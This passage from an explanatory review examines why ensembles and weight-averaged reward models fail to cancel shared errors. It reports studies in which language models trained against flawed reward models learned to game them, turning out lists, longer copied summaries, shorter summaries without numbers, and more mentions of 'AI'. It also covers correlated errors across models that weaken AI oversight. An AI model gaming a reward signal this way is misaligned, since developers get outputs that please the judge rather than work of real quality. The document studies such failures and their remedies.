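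Even when an ensemble's members had different pretraining, they shared some errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. In each case, training against individual members pushed the outputs in the same direction.

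On the third task, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with a news article, ensembles helped little and different pretraining hardly mattered. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short outputs. This looks like simplicity bias, though they didn't test for it directly.

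These ensembles averaged the models' scores, not their weights. Eisenstein and colleagues note that earlier work on averaging the weights of reward models used only models with the same pretraining, the less diverse of the two groups they studied.

### A bias that averaging made more consistent

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested a weight average on a bias that was built into the data. They made the bias as follows:

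1. They trained a language model to give two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". About half the time it gave a helpful, safe answer that kept mentioning "AI", and otherwise a poor answer that didn't.
2. They collected four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. They trained reward models to prefer the top response over the bottom one.

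In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", compared with 0.1% where only the rejected response did. GPT-4.1 didn't favor the word itself, since it usually chose the version without it when two responses were otherwise similar. But the labels don't show why a response was chosen, so mentioning "AI" looks like a sign of quality.

Hahm and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with a weight-averaged one made with WARM and with two other methods meant to resist spurious features. InfoRM is designed to discard information that doesn't help predict the preference. RRM adds training pairs whose rejected response is a good answer to a different prompt, so that cues unrelated to the prompt appear in both preferred and rejected responses. The second column below comes from 1,000 pairs of similar responses, one with "AI" and one without. The third gives the highest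 share of responses mentioning "AI" during reinforcement learning, up from 19% at the start.

| Reward model | Prefers the response with "AI" (%) | Highest share of responses with "AI" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 100 |
| Weight average | 96.8 | 100 |
| InfoRM | 87.0 | 59 |
| RRM | 62.6 | 67 |

The share also rose faster with the weight average than with InfoRM or RRM.

If the cancelling argument is right, averaging will not remove the bias, because all the averaged models learned it from the same labels, so it is part of the shared component $s$.

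Less noise can also explain why the weight average preferred responses that mention "AI" more consistently than a single model did. Suppose that mentioning "AI" adds a fixed amount to the score, and that other differences between the two responses add noise. The ordinary reward model scored responses with "AI" 0.61 higher on average, and the weight average scored them 0.64 higher, so the bias hardly changed. If the noise is normally distributed, the single model's preference rate of 76.9% means that the bias is 0.74 standard deviations of the noise, and the weight average's rate of 96.8% means that it is 1.85, so the noise must have shrunk by a factor of about 2.5. Averaging six models would do this if all the noise were specific to each run.

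That calculation is only a rough check, because reward models can differ in scale and some of the noise is surely shared. The reinforcement learning results are also harder to interpret than those on matched pairs, because in this set-up the responses mentioning "AI" really were better and the weight average improved quality. The final language model beat the original more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. When Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models that penalized the word "AI" to pick the best of several responses, the share mentioning "AI" still rose.

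The correlation between quality and bias was artificial, but it can matter even when it is rare in the data. Mixing 5% of pairs with this correlation into ordinary preference data produced about as much amplification when a reward model selected the best of several responses.

### Language models from different developers

Different companies pretrain their models separately, but the models' errors are still correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, as did sharing an architecture.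 More accurate models agreed more, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' errors diverse again.

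Even models that err independently will agree more often than random choice among wrong answers predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used the other models in their set of 38 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and still found more agreement than chance would give. They also measured how differently two models write by testing how much better their outputs compress together than apart. Excess agreement, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost none of the excess agreement.

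For voting, correlated errors reduce the number of models that effectively count. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. This is the variance formula in another form.

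Correlations between pairs can understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and each independently gets 20% of the others wrong. Two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. Ten are all wrong on 5.0%, and adding more models barely lowers this.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. This is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Any method that returns one of the models' answers can therefore score at most 94.8% on this set. The count is small, and some of the 17 may be grading errors, since a faulty answer key can cause every model to be marked wrong.

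Shared errors also depend on the format of the questions. On a set of 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when the models could choose from a list of answers, but all of them got the same ten questions wrong when they had to write their own. With enough models choosing from a list, one may pick the right answer by luck.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors partly explain this gap, but an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one. Chen found that votes among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than their best member. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group of three beat three samples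 from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

Different developers thus provide some diversity, but much less than the number of models suggests.

### Remedies and their cost for weight averaging

Separate pretraining gave the clearest gain in the reward model experiments, but it takes the most compute. It requires pretraining several models and running all of them, because their weights can't simply be averaged. The learned transformations of Li and Shen might eventually make averaging possible. A compromise that takes less compute is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on different auxiliary tasks first, as in *Model Ratatouille*. Their weights can usually still be averaged, but errors from the original pretraining can remain in every copy.

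More varied fine-tuning data can move a shortcut from the shared component $s$ into the environment-specific components, where averaging dilutes it. But it also makes loss barriers between the models more likely, because they may come to rely on different mechanisms.

New data also has to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new preferences on the outputs of their latest language model and retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset. By the fifth round, the share of pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned "AI" had fallen from 41.2% to 16.9%. The bias grew much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. The data became less biased mainly because both responses in most pairs now mentioned "AI", which is not the kind of variety a developer would want.

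Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily prevent averaging. On Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues got their best weight average from models trained with three different objectives. InfoRM and RRM reduced the bias but also lowered quality considerably. Hahm and colleagues tested them separately, so we don't know whether averaging several such models would recover some of the lost quality.

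Developers can also limit how hard they optimize against a flawed reward model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that generate several responses and select one by its score. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. Where quality rises and then falls, their algorithm finds the peak and stops there. This doesn't make the models any harder to average, and it works even if all the reward models share the error. However, it requires some examples with known true quality, and the error stays in the reward model.
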